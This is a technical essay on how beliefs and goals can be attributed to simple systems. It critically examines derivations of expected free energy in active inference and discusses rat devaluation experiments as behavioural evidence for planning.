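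For the second test, suppose rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each step of delay. A mouse that always follows the lamp expects a reward of 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. In state L, going left is worth 0.9 now plus 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 later, which is 9.0 in total. Going right once and then following the lamp is worth 0.1 + 8.1 = 8.2. The mouse passes the test because it goes left, which is worth more.

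Other proposals can fail. Suppose we keep the same lamp and map but say that the food never moves. If the mouse is in state L and the lamp flashes right, the two signals cancel, so the belief should return to 0.5. Instead, the mouse enters state R, to which the map assigns a belief of 0.1. Under the original model, the proposal that the mouse wants to avoid food also fails, because the mouse should then go right in state L, and it doesn't.

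Many other proposed interpretations are also consistent. The lamp's assumed reliability could be 60% or 99% without changing what the mouse does. One consistent interpretation even assumes that the food never moves and the lamp is never wrong. Under that interpretation, a mouse in state L is certain that the food is on the left, so it believes a right flash is impossible. Bayes' rule does not specify what to believe after an event considered impossible, so after a right flash the mouse may become certain that the food is on the right. A mouse that changes its mind at every contrary flash can therefore be interpreted as believing that the food never moves.

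The tests are also too strict in one respect. Virgo and colleagues prove that if every input can take a finite machine from any state to any other, however improbably, a consistent map must assign the same belief to all the machine's states. If our mouse entered the wrong state once in a thousand flashes, L and R would have to stand for the same belief. Then going left in one and right in the other could be optimal only if the arms were equally good. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition doesn't cover approximate inference. Real neurons are noisy, so a biologist would need an approximate version of the definition to apply it to a rat.

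Passing the tests also does not require planning as comparison. The mouse just follows the lamp, and in state L nothing in it represents the right arm or that arm's value of 8.2. We calculated that value to check the interpretation.

### Goals attributed from behaviour alone

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) attribute beliefs and goals to a system without referring to its internal states. They assume that a theorist knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist then imagines an environment with a success signal that the system cannot see. If the system's behaviour maximises the probability of at least one success in this environment, the theorist may attribute the corresponding beliefs and goal to it. Philosophers who deny that thermostats are agents believe that a true agent needs something more, but McGregor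 and colleagues take no position on this.

Every system has at least one such interpretation, because all behaviour is optimal if success is equally likely whatever the system does. A stricter requirement, that the system's behaviour be the only optimal behaviour, would exclude these trivial cases. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that all deterministic systems meet this requirement and no others do. Random behaviour is a mixture of other behaviours, at least one of which must do as well as the mixture, so it is never the only optimal behaviour. For any deterministic system, the theorist can imagine an environment in which a single departure from its actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible. Under that interpretation, the toy mouse follows the lamp because it believes that it could never succeed after a single failure to follow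 it.

McGregor and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone can separate agents from non-agents in principle by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. They raise this doubt about the work of Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who assume well-defined classes of agents and non-agents and then calculate which class better explains a system's behaviour. The theorem does not rule out this method, since a researcher can restrict the tasks considered, but the researcher must then justify the restriction.

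They also find that the attributed beliefs do not always follow the ordinary version of Bayes' rule. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once in two steps. At the first step, it has a 90% chance of succeeding and entering room X, and otherwise fails and enters room Y. It cannot tell the rooms apart. At the second step, action A succeeds in X and action B succeeds in Y. An observer using Bayes' rule would say that the system is probably in X. But a system in X has already succeeded, so only its choice in Y matters. Choosing B guarantees at least one success, while choosing A leaves the probability at 90%. The optimal system therefore acts as if it were certain of being in Y.

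McGregor and colleagues prove that we may always update the beliefs we attribute to an optimal system as if it had not yet succeeded, which they call value-laden filtering. If the theorist rewrites the environment so that success can happen only once, the ordinary updating rule works again and the behaviour stays the same. The beliefs we attribute to the system therefore depend partly on how we write down its goal.

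This result can fail when memory is limited. A driver who must take the second exit but cannot remember whether they have passed the first will fail if they always leave or never leave. Leaving with probability one half at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best the driver can do. McGregor and colleagues construct a related problem in which the best behaviour is random, and we cannot attribute to the system beliefs that update by value-laden filtering.

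### Thermostats, doorstops and detectives

In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their theorem covered only regulators that were not unnecessarily complex, and researchers in artificial life have since built many systems that do their jobs with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove instead that an observer can interpret every good regulator as *having* a model of its environment.

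They assume that the regulator and its environment are deterministic and change in discrete steps. The observer chooses a good set *G* of combined states in which the goal is satisfied. The system is a good regulator if *G* contains a non-empty regulating set *R* that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. Beliefs are sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. When the regulator is in state *m*, the observer reads it as believing that the environment's state is in $\psi(m)$ and wanting it to be in $\phi(m)$, where

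$$\psi(m) = \{\,y : (m,y) \in R\,\}, \qquad \phi(m) = \{\,y : (m,y) \in G\,\}.$$

Virgo and colleagues prove that the system is a good regulator with these sets exactly when its beliefs update consistently, at least one state has a non-empty belief, and every belief implies that the goal is satisfied. A consistent update may lose information, but it may not rule out anything that is still possible.

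Suppose a thermostat should keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The temperature rises by one degree per step with the heating on and falls by one with it off. The thermostat turns the heating off when the new temperature is 23 or more, turns it on at 21 or less, and leaves it as it is at 22. If it starts with the heating on at 21 degrees, it cycles through four combinations, which form a regulating set: on at 21, on at 22, off at 23 and off at 22. We can read the thermostat as believing that the room is at 21 or 22 degrees when the heating is on, and at 22 or 23 when it is off.

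However, the observer could choose a larger regulating set, which includes temperatures from 19 to 24 with the heating on and from 20 to 25 with it off. Under this interpretation the same thermostat has much vaguer beliefs, and its wiring gives no reason to prefer either interpretation.

The theorem covers so many systems partly because the model can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. Its belief is always the whole regulating set, so there is little reason to take the interpretation seriously. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects is at the other extreme, since the beliefs attributed to the detective would change with each clue. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the difference is how "intertwined" a system is with its environment, but they do not yet have a measure of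 this.

### How this differs from the free energy principle

In the account of conservative particles, the fish's beliefs and preferences both follow from the dynamics of the fish and its actual environment, so a theorist does not propose a goal and then test it. In Biehl and Virgo's framework, the theorist states the model and the rewards separately, and the system's dynamics can be inconsistent with either one.

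This view allows for mistakes. The free energy principle has trouble describing them because it counts whatever a system usually senses as preferred. A biologist might propose that a moth circling a lamp is trying to fly straight, and that its model treats every bright light as a distant moon. Flying at a constant angle to the moon produces a straight path, but doing the same with a nearby lamp produces a curved one. The moth would then be acting correctly according to its model but failing to fly straight. The proposal would be wrong if the moth's turns did not fit this model.

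The free energy principle, in turn, has the advantages of handling continuous time and allowing approximate inference, which matters for a system as messy as a brain. Virgo and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a consistency equation might make its assumptions clearer, but they could not say what the equation would be. In their 2025 paper on regulators, they see a resemblance between the two theories but still do not know whether there is a precise connection. The observer also still chooses where to draw the system's boundary, a choice that instrumentalists emphasise when they criticise Markov blankets.

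### Choosing among interpretations

A critic could say that this freedom makes the attribution of goals worthless. If a doorstop has beliefs and the toy mouse may be following the lamp because it fears doom, an interpretation seems to reflect the observer more than the system. McGregor and colleagues concede part of this objection. Their framework determines which interpretations are permissible but offers no way to rank them.

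The doom interpretation offers no predictive gain in Dennett's sense, because we have to describe everything the mouse does to specify the environment in which any departure is fatal. This is like sending the picture dot by dot. Even the sensible interpretation of the mouse, with its food and rewards, is longer than the rule "go to the side of the last flash". By Dennett's standard, we therefore have no good reason to treat the mouse as an agent, although it passes Biehl and Virgo's tests. The standard does support treating the chess player in the Game of Life as an agent, because any description that leaves out its goal is far less manageable.

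We can't use predictive gain to choose between interpretations that are equally short and make the same predictions. For example, we could reverse both the mouse's goal and its belief, saying that it dislikes food and believes the lamp usually flashes on the wrong side, and this would work exactly as well as the original interpretation. To choose between them, we need facts from outside the mouse's dynamics. Virgo and colleagues mention what a device's designer intended and what natural selection favoured. A rat's ancestors survived by eating, which seems a good reason to reject the interpretation on which it dislikes food. Enactivists would appeal to the rat's need to maintain itself, and Virgo and colleagues suggest formalising this by letting the good set contain every state in which the system still exists.

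Neither predictive gain nor evolutionary history establishes that a system compares options. Two chess programs could make identical moves, one by searching possible continuations and the other by looking up each position in an enormous table. Dennett wouldn't object to calling both chess players. He writes that rules of thought need not be explicitly represented, any more than the principles of aerodynamics are in a bird's wing.

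Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short computer program should be able to translate the system's physical states into the interpretation. This could distinguish the two chess programs if the interpretation includes the moves they consider and reject. A short program could read these moves from the memory of the chess program that searches, but for the one that uses a table, the translating program would have to do the search itself. The length of a program depends somewhat on the programming language, so the criterion is least reliable for systems as simple as thermostats. To apply it to a rat, researchers would need brain recordings detailed enough to test whether a short program can find the rejected route in them.

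## Whether expected free energy follows from the free energy principle

Much of the disagreement over planning depends on whether the mathematics of the free energy principle implies that certain systems minimise expected free energy. If it does, those systems seek information as a matter of physics. If it doesn't, a modeller who builds an agent this way has chosen to make it curious, and the claim that a real animal, such as a fish, is curious needs evidence about that animal. Two arguments support the implication. One calculates the probabilities of a noise-free particle's paths, and the other extends variational free energy to observations that an agent has not yet made.

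### An identity that also holds for dice

For a conservative particle, the surprisal of a course of behaviour equals its expected cost minus its expected information gain. In a footnote, Friston and colleagues point out that the information gain is then just the entropy of the particle's sensory paths, given its behaviour. They admit that assuming no noise may therefore seem to make the information gain "trivial".

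It is easy to see why. Suppose, in discrete terms, that the external path and the behaviour *α* together fix the sensory path *s*. The information gain is then $H[p(s \mid \alpha)]$, and

$$G(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{p(s \mid \alpha)}\big[-\ln p(s)\big] - H[p(s \mid \alpha)] = D\big(p(s \mid \alpha) \,\|\, p(s)\big) = -\ln p(\alpha).$$

The last step requires only that the sensory path determines the behaviour, so that $p(s \mid \alpha) = p(s)/p(\alpha)$ for every sensory path that leads to *α*. The formula no longer contains any variable for the outside world, and the same identity holds whenever one quantity is a function of another.

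For example, a machine reads a die and lights a green lamp for one to four and a red lamp for five or six. Each number has a surprisal of ln 6, or 1.79, so the expected surprisal is 1.79 for both lamps. The green lamp leaves four numbers possible, so its information gain is ln 4, or 1.39, and its expected free energy is 0.41. The red lamp leaves two, so its gain is 0.69 and its expected free energy is 1.10. The more frequent lamp has the lower expected free energy, as the lemma requires. But the machine reads the die either way and learns no more when it lights the green lamp, so the "gain" only measures how many numbers light the same lamp.

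The identity also fits a creature with no curiosity, such as an animal that leaves its dark corner only when a noise startles it. This happens one day in ten, and the animal then runs past a cue that shows left or right equally often. The two sensory histories that go with running each have a probability of 0.05, so running has an expected surprisal of 3.00, an information gain of 0.69 and an expected free energy of 2.30. The animal learns nothing by staying in the corner, but staying has an expected free energy of only 0.11, so the animal does best by this measure when it avoids the cue.

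Staying scores better because, under the lemma, the animal prefers whatever it usually senses, and this animal usually sits in the dark. An animal that visited the cue nine days in ten would satisfy the identity equally well, because its preferences would then match what it sensed on those visits. The result is therefore nearly a tautology about the system's usual behaviour.

A defender can reply that the same is true of the principle of least action, which physicists still find useful. This is a good defence of the lemma as a way of describing behaviour. But a physicist who uses least action supplies a formula for the system's energy, and the predicted path can then turn out to be wrong. The counterpart here would be a set of preferences fixed independently of the behaviour. For example, one might record what a fish usually senses in one stream and use those frequencies as its preferences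 in another. The fish could then fail to minimise expected free energy. However, the lemma would not support the prediction that the fish will minimise it, because the lemma uses whatever frequencies hold in the second stream.

### Treating noise as part of the world

Friston and colleagues reply to the worry about triviality by counting sensory noise as part of the outside world, the same relabelling that made the jamming lever equal to the hopper. This would extend the lemma to many more systems, but the information gain would be just as trivial because, as stated in the footnote, it still equals the entropy of the sensory paths.

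The relabelling also changes what counts as information. Suppose an agent likes every view equally and can look at either a cue or a television screen. The cue has two equally likely readings, and the screen shows one of eight equally likely patterns of static. If the static is noise, the agent learns nothing from the screen and prefers the cue by 0.69 nats. If each pattern is a hidden cause, looking at the screen resolves ln 8 (2.08) nats of uncertainty, so the agent prefers the screen.

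A related problem is that the lemma does not single out expected free energy. Ambiguity is the same for every path of a conservative particle, so one can add any multiple of it to the score without changing how the paths rank:

$$G_k(a) = D\big(q(o \mid a) \,\|\, \tilde p(o)\big) + k\, \mathbb{E}_{q(x \mid a)}\big[H[p(o \mid x)]\big].$$

Expected free energy is the case where *k* is 1. If *k* is 0, only the risk remains, and the lemma supports that score just as well. An engineer whose agent has noisy senses must choose a value for *k*, and the choice affects behaviour. When *k* is 0, for example, the jamming lever scores the same as the hopper. Keeping the ambiguity term, as Friston and colleagues do in applications, is sensible for a designer, but it does not follow from a theorem about particles for which ambiguity never arises.

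### From frequencies to beliefs

The lemma averages over how often external paths actually occur with a given behaviour, $p(\eta \mid \alpha)$. The simulations replace this distribution with the agent's beliefs, $q(\eta \mid \alpha)$. Friston and colleagues describe the resulting score as an expectation based on the agent's beliefs about the current state of affairs, and say this gives behaviour its "belief-dependent or epistemic aspect", which they call curiosity. Curiosity in the ordinary sense therefore appears only after $q$ is substituted for $p$.

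For a conservative particle, one can justify the step by definition, because the beliefs the theorist assigns to it are the exact probabilities. Those beliefs therefore cannot be wrong about how the particle's sensations relate to their causes.

A programmed agent can be wrong about its environment. Suppose that the cue in the T-maze has broken and now points left or right at random, but the rat still trusts it. The cue carries no information about the food, but the rat expects to gain 0.69 nats from it and goes to look, so only the score that uses the rat's beliefs predicts the visit. Scoring by the agent's beliefs is therefore the better rule for modelling animals, which are often wrong, but it agrees with the rule in the lemma only if the agent's model is accurate. Since the physics covers only agents without such errors, the argument for using this rule in simulations rests on how well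 it predicts behaviour.

### Earlier critiques and the move to paths

Critics had already found gaps in the theory's account of perception. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examined the original version, which concerned states instead of paths. They gave counterexamples to its central lemma and showed that papers had used non-equivalent definitions of a Markov blanket. They also showed that, where the lemma holds, the belief attributed to the system must equal the exact conditional probability. They concluded that the theory's talk of inference had not been justified.

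Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied the same year in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*. They mainly discuss solenoidal flow, the circulating part of a system's motion that keeps it out of equilibrium, and how it couples the different sets of states. They also distinguish exact from approximate Bayesian inference, and treat the equality that Biehl and colleagues found as the exact case.

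Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022) then tested the assumptions on simple linear systems in *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?* They found that the required blankets and solenoidal flows occur together only for a narrow range of parameters, and that systems in this range lack the asymmetry between perception and action that is normal in living things. They also found that a central step in the argument equates the average motion of a system's states with the motion of the average state. This fails even in linear systems, because how a system moves from a given blanket state depends on how it got there. In a published comment, Heins and Da Costa accepted that sparse connections between states do not guarantee a Markov blanket, but argued that blankets should become more common as systems grow larger.

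The path version avoids several of these objections. It does not assume a steady state, so it needs no special conditions on the solenoidal flow. Its blanket condition follows directly from the pattern of influences, because the surprisal of a complete path splits into a term that does not depend on internal states and a term that does not depend on external states. The problem of how the system reached its present state mostly disappears, because a path includes its own past.

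The path version keeps the equality between beliefs and exact conditional probabilities, adopting it as a definition. The 2021 disagreement over whether this equality justifies talk of inference therefore remains unresolved. The identity for expected free energy would hold even if the particle inferred nothing, because it contains frequencies and no beliefs.

### Free energy extended into the future

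The other argument doesn't depend on the physics of paths. Every state of an organism changes to lower free energy, including the states that select its actions. A consistent agent must therefore expect its actions to lower free energy in the future. It cannot know its future observations, so it has to lower the expected value of that free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept the outline of this argument and ask whether its last step leads to the quantity called expected free energy.

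Variational free energy compares the belief an agent holds after an observation with its generative model. Millidge and colleagues keep these terms and average them over the observations that the agent predicts. They call the result the free energy of the future:

$$F_{\text{fut}}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,x \mid a)}\big[\ln q(x \mid o,a) - \ln \tilde p(o,x)\big].$$

Expected free energy is

$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,x \mid a)}\big[\ln q(x \mid a) - \ln \tilde p(o,x)\big],$$

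where $\tilde p(o,x)$ is a generative model biased towards preferred outcomes. The formulas differ only in their first terms. The free energy of the future contains the belief after the observation, and expected free energy contains the belief before it. The average difference between the logarithms of those beliefs is the expected information gain, so

$$F_{\text{fut}}(a) = G(a) + IG(a).$$

Expected free energy is therefore the free energy of the future minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity in expected free energy comes from how researchers defined it, not from variational inference. They add that the free energy of the future is an upper bound on the expected surprisal of outcomes, just as variational free energy is an upper bound on the surprisal of present observations. Expected free energy is a lower bound if the agent's inferences are accurate,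 so minimizing it can widen the gap between it and the expected surprisal it was supposed to approximate.

They also find that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. Variational free energy penalises large changes in belief. This makes sense for an observation already made, because beliefs should change no more than the evidence requires. Applied to future observations, the same penalty favours those that will change the agent's beliefs least.

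How strong this effect is depends on where the modeller puts the preferences. If they concern outcomes and the agent otherwise uses its ordinary beliefs, $F_{\text{fut}}$ is simply the expected cost. In the T-maze, restoring the information gain to the scores of 1.561 for the cue and 1.886 for an arm gives 2.254 for both, and the rat is indifferent. If the preferences concern hidden states instead, the formula becomes

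$$F_{\text{fut}}(a) = D\big(q(x \mid a) \,\|\, \tilde p(x)\big) + H[q(o \mid a)],$$

and the agent avoids any observation it cannot predict. A cue with two equally likely readings then costs 0.69 nats more than a blank wall in an equally preferred place. The extension gives the rat no reason to look at the cue in the first case and a reason to look away in the second.

Millidge and colleagues propose another objective, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it wants:

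$$D\big(q(o,x \mid a) \,\|\, \tilde p(o,x)\big).$$

Unlike expected free energy, the new objective reduces to variational free energy once the observation arrives, so it can serve for both perception and planning. When preferences are over outcomes and inference is accurate, it equals the risk, which is the score with *k* set to 0. It therefore rewards information gain, but it also rewards the static on the television screen. Its starting point, that an agent should make the future it predicts resemble the one it desires, is a plausible design principle, but it does not follow from variational inference.

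Their analysis covers agents that work in discrete time, and they allow that the continuous-time theory might provide a principled origin for curiosity. The path lemma, published later, is a natural candidate, but the animal in the dark corner satisfies it without being curious.

### Four formulas and a missing foundation

Papers on active inference write expected free energy in four ways. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) try to derive all four from a single definition, a task they call the unification problem. They separate the *forecast*, which is what the agent predicts will happen if it follows a plan, from the *target*, which is what it wants to happen. Many papers use the same symbol for the agent's preferences and its predicted outcomes, although the predictions change with every observation and the preferences usually don't.

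Two of the four formulas are the ones introduced with the T-maze. One is cost minus information gain, the other is risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, and they are always equal. The other two formulas measure risk over hidden states instead. One adds ambiguity to this risk, and the other rearranges the same terms as an entropy and an expected energy. These two are also equal to each other, and they are never lower than the first two.

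Champion and colleagues find a justification in the literature only for risk over states, which a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston derives from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states. But under this definition, the familiar formula with information gain, which expresses curiosity most clearly, is only a lower bound on expected free energy, and minimising a lower bound does not minimise the quantity itself. Starting from risk over outcomes recovers all four formulas, two of them as upper bounds, but Champion and colleagues know of no justification for starting there, so the information-gain formula still lacks a foundation.

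Starting from outcomes also restricts what an agent can want, because the derivation requires the target to relate states to outcomes in the same way as the forecast. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two outcomes, where each state produces its own outcome 60% of the time and the other outcome 40% of the time. Suppose the agent wants the first outcome 80% of the time. The preferred probabilities of the two states would then have to be 2 and −1, which is impossible. Even if the first state always held, the first outcome would occur only 60% of the time.

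The restriction can remove the motive to explore. Suppose the rat can look at the cue or at a blank wall and likes being in either place equally. If it simply gives equal preference to the three things it might see, each has a preferred probability of one third. Looking at the cue then scores 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41 and looking at the wall scores 1.10, so the rat chooses the cue, which has the lower score.

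If the preferences over outcomes must follow from preferences over states, the wall's appearance gets a preferred probability of one half and each cue reading gets one quarter. The cue now scores 1.39 − 0.69 = 0.69, the same as the wall. The rat's interest in the cue came from the extra weight the first set of preferences gave to cue readings.

### Kenny's alternative

Kenny reaches a similar diagnosis by checking the usual derivation line by line. To obtain cost minus information gain from the expected value of variational free energy, he finds, one needs two approximations:

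$$q(x \mid o) \approx q(x), \qquad p(x,o) \approx q(x \mid o)\, p(o).$$

The first amounts to assuming that an observation will not change the agent's beliefs. Together, they make hidden states and observations independent, so the information gain is zero. The derivation therefore produces a reward for learning from assumptions that leave nothing to learn, which Kenny calls "clearly problematic".

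Without the approximations, he gets

$$D\big(q(x) \,\|\, p(x)\big) + H[q(o)],$$

where $p(x)$ is the model that describes the states the agent prefers. This is the free energy of the future with preferences over states, so Kenny and Millidge and colleagues arrive at the same quantity. Kenny drops the entropy and has the agent minimise the divergence alone. One advantage is that standard algorithms are guaranteed to lower a divergence of this kind at every update, whereas expected free energy comes with no such guarantee.

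Kenny's agent may still explore. The divergence is never smaller than a measure of how far outcomes depart from preferred ones, minus the information gain, so Kenny argues that lowering the divergence will tend to make the agent more informed. He notes that this is not guaranteed, because the relation is an inequality and the outcome term can change too. In the choice between the cue and the wall, with the places equally preferred, the divergence is 0.69 for both, so it gives the agent no reason to choose the cue.

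Kenny also observes that the free energy principle does not precisely define the objective for action. If so, agents that minimise expected free energy, the free energy of the expected future or Kenny's divergence could all be consistent with it.

### Putting curiosity into the prior

More recent work tries to recover expected free energy from ordinary variational inference by changing the generative model. As Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, recount, earlier researchers had subtracted an information term from free energy, but only for the part of the model that covers the future. They wanted a single objective for the whole model. They therefore multiply it by the agent's preferences and by three "epistemic priors":

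$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde p(a) &\propto \exp\big(H[q(x \mid a)]\big),\\
\tilde p(x) &\propto \exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta \mid x)}\,H[q(o \mid x,\theta)]\big),\\
\tilde p(o,x) &\propto \exp\big(D(q(\theta \mid o,x) \,\|\, q(\theta \mid x))\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Here *θ* stands for fixed features of the world, such as which arm holds the food. The prior over plans favours plans that could lead to many different states. The prior over states favours states with predictable observations, and the last prior favours observations that will change the agent's beliefs about *θ*. With these priors, the variational free energy of the enlarged model equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans, plus a complexity penalty and a constant.

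The result is correct and useful. It shows that variational inference can implement curiosity, but it does not explain why an agent is curious, because the modeller builds the curiosity into the priors. A prior normally describes what an agent expects before it does any inference, whereas these priors depend on *q*, the beliefs that the inference is still computing. They are also the exponentiated terms of expected free energy. If the modeller reversed the sign in the last prior, minimising variational free energy would make the agent avoid learning.

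Three experiments show the effect of the priors. In a T-maze, the agent had to visit a cue below the junction to find out which arm held a reward. In a harder maze, it could settle for a safe reward of 0.33 or try for a reward of 1 at a hidden goal. A cue revealed the goal but moved the agent to a random location, so the right next move depended on where it landed. In the third task, DoorKey, the agent had to find a key and unlock a door while seeing only a small area around itself. The table gives each agent's success rate and, for the mazes, how often it visited the cue, both as percentages of attempts.

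| Agent | T-maze: success / cue | Harder maze: success / cue | DoorKey: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| With epistemic priors | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 89 |
| Preferences only | 48 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 |
| Preferences, corrected for optimism | 52 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 89 |
| Expected free energy, recursive scoring | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 | not tested |
| Expected free energy, fixed plans | 100 / 100 | 61 / 66 | not tested |

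The correction for optimism stops the agent from planning as though chance events will go its way. In DoorKey, all of the improvement came from this correction. The epistemic priors had no effect on performance because the agent saw the key and the door anyway while moving around.

The mazes show that epistemic priors are enough to make an agent seek information. Nuijten and colleagues also call them necessary, which is true only among the agents they compared. The agents without these priors could make their future actions depend on the location they reached but not on what the cue had shown, so they could not represent using the cue and gave it no value. In the first T-maze, the utility maximiser that expected to learn visits the cue without such a prior.

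### Where the goals come from

The arguments also have different implications for a system's goals. In the path derivation, the goals are the frequencies of the system's own sensory histories, so nobody has to supply them. The drawback is that a system can never regularly fail to get what it wants. The agent that preferred red but lived in an entirely blue environment kept its preference for red in table C, but under the path derivation it would prefer blue.

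In the path derivation, preferences and the model come from the same set of frequencies, so they cannot conflict in the way Champion and colleagues found. Using one symbol for both preferences and predicted outcomes treats them as the same thing, which can cause errors in designed agents but is close to the lemma's claim about particles.

In the variational derivations, the preferences are an input, written $\tilde p$ in every formula, and lowering free energy does not produce them. Kenny describes two ways to provide them. A designer can specify which states the agent should be in at the end of a task. Alternatively, the agent can learn a model of its own actions from training data. Its preferences are then the distribution of states those actions lead to in the long run, so its goals come from whoever chose the data.

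Animals have no designer, so natural selection and learning would have to provide both their preferences and any curiosity. This could well have happened, because information is often useful. But this explanation comes from biology, and it implies that the strength of curiosity should vary between species and environments, whereas the formula for expected free energy fixes it.

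## Whether behaviour can show that a system plans and what its goal is

If the mathematics doesn't establish that a real animal plans, the evidence has to come from the animal, and most of the available evidence is behaviour. But different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same choices, and so can different mechanisms, only some of which compare options. Experimenters can narrow down both the beliefs and goals and the mechanism by changing something and seeing how the animal responds.

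### Two rats that choose alike

Suppose food lies to the left or right of a junction. A keen rat is 80% sure the food is on the left and gives finding it a utility of +1. An averse rat is 20% sure the food is on the left and gives finding it a utility of −1. Both give finding nothing a utility of 0.

For the keen rat, going left has an expected utility of 0.8 and going right 0.2. For the averse rat, the figures are −0.2 and −0.8. Both rats therefore favour left by 0.6. If each rat chooses a side with probability proportional to the exponential of that side's expected utility, both go left with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, or about 65%. As long as their beliefs stay the same, we cannot distinguish them by running more trials. Adding an information term would not distinguish them either, because entering either arm reveals where the food is.

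McGregor and colleagues point out that, in general, we can't infer an agent's preferences from its choices unless we know its beliefs, and we can't infer its beliefs without knowing something about its preferences.

An experimenter can tell the two rats apart by changing their beliefs in a known way, for example by putting the food behind glass on the left, where both can see it. The keen rat then goes left 73% of the time and the averse rat 27%. Doubling the amount of food instead would leave their behaviour identical, because if the utilities become +2 and −2, both rats favour the left by 1.2 and go there 77% of the time.

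This assumes that both rats believe what they see. Someone could still insist that the averse rat likes food but takes seeing it on the left as a sign that it is on the right. The experimenter could respond by letting the rats smell the food, or by leading them to it and back. Anyone defending the reversed interpretation would then have to attribute another odd belief to the rat for each new source of evidence, which is always possible but soon makes the interpretation not worth considering.

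### Optimal for some beliefs

Friston and colleagues invoke a complete class theorem, one of a family that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. These theorems cover only decision rules that no other rule dominates. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. McGregor and colleagues summarise the theorems as showing that, under conditions that vary between versions, an undominated rule is optimal for some prior beliefs about the state of the world.

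Suppose a lamp points to the food 80% of the time. The table gives the success rates of four rules that a rat that wants food could follow, and the prior beliefs that make each rule optimal.

| Rule | Success if food is left | Success if food is right | Optimal if prior belief in "left" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the lamp | 80% | 80% | 20% to 80% |
| Always go left | 100% | 0% | 80% or more |
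| Always go right | 0% | 100% | 20% or less |
| Go against the lamp | 20% | 20% | never |

Going against the lamp is the only dominated rule, but even that rule becomes optimal if the rat dislikes food, or if it wants food and believes that the lamp is usually wrong. A theorist who can choose both the beliefs and the preferences can therefore make any rule in the table optimal.

Expected free energy can be fitted to behaviour just as easily. Suppose each arm always leads to its own distinctive view, so there is no ambiguity and nothing to learn. The standard agent then chooses each arm with a probability equal to the preferred probability of that arm's view. If a rat goes left 65% of the time, a modeller can match it exactly by giving the left-hand view a preferred probability of 0.65. To find out anything about the rat, the modeller has to fix part of the model beforehand, perhaps by measuring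 the rat's preferences in a different task.

### A planner and a table of its choices

Now suppose we know what the rat believes and wants, but not how it chooses. A planner that has solved a maze behaves the same as a lookup table that lists the planner's choice in every situation so far. They differ when something changes, for example when the food on the left starts to make animals ill, or a wall blocks the usual route and leaves a longer one open. Once the planner learns of the change, it works out a new choice, while the table still contains the old one.

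A larger table could include entries for these changes. If a maze has ten corridors that can each be open or blocked, the table needs 1,024 entries for every position, and more if the food can change too. Behaviour can therefore rule out small tables but not a table with an entry for everything the experimenter tries. The case for planning gets stronger as an animal copes with more changes that neither its own experience nor its ancestors' could have prepared it for.

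Performance may not reveal large differences, even between agents that plan. In the two navigation tasks of *Active inference for action-unaware agents*, agents that had to infer their own past actions performed about as well as agents that had access to that information.

### Making an outcome worthless

Psychologists have used a version of this comparison on rats for decades. Akam, Costa and Dayan describe the usual design in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015). A rat learns to press two levers that deliver different foods. The experimenter then devalues one food away from the levers, by pairing it with illness or letting the rat eat its fill. Finally, the rat can press either lever, but neither delivers food.

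Experimenters withhold the food so that the rat can't learn by trial and error that one lever now produces something unpleasant. They use two levers because a rat that was merely less hungry, or discouraged by the lack of food, would press both less. If the rat presses less only on the devalued lever, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with what it has learned about the food.

Rats can adjust their choices when a food becomes less valuable to them. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, researchers let rats eat their fill of one of two foods, then gave them five minutes with the two levers that had earned those foods, without delivering any food. Three groups with different drug treatments all pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten (p < 0.001), with no significant difference between the groups.

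Other rats fail the test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned to associate sucrose pellets with illness ate far fewer of them, but when pressing produced no pellets, they pressed as much as healthy controls did. They pressed less than the controls only when pressing produced pellets again. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. Akam and colleagues report that extensive training can turn an action that responds to devaluation into a habit.

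These results count against treating an animal's preferences as a record of what it usually senses, because a rat that has eaten sucrose for weeks can stop pressing for it after a single large meal, long before its usual experience has changed. The results also count against the standard active-inference agent as a complete model of a rat, since that agent would respond to every change in its preferences and rats sometimes do not. Adding a prior that favours habitual plans, as de Vries does, might reproduce these failures to respond.

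Passing the test does not require simulating the future. An agent can store a number *M*(*a*,*x*) for how often action *a* leads later to state *x*, and multiply it by the present value of that state:

$$Q(a) = \sum_x M(a,x)\,R(x).$$

This store is called a successor representation. When the food loses its value, *R* changes, and this changes the choice without any search through possible futures. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* suggests that part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, might work this way. Damage to the dorsomedial part stops animals from adjusting to a changed reward, while rats with damage to the dorsolateral part keep adjusting even after overtraining.

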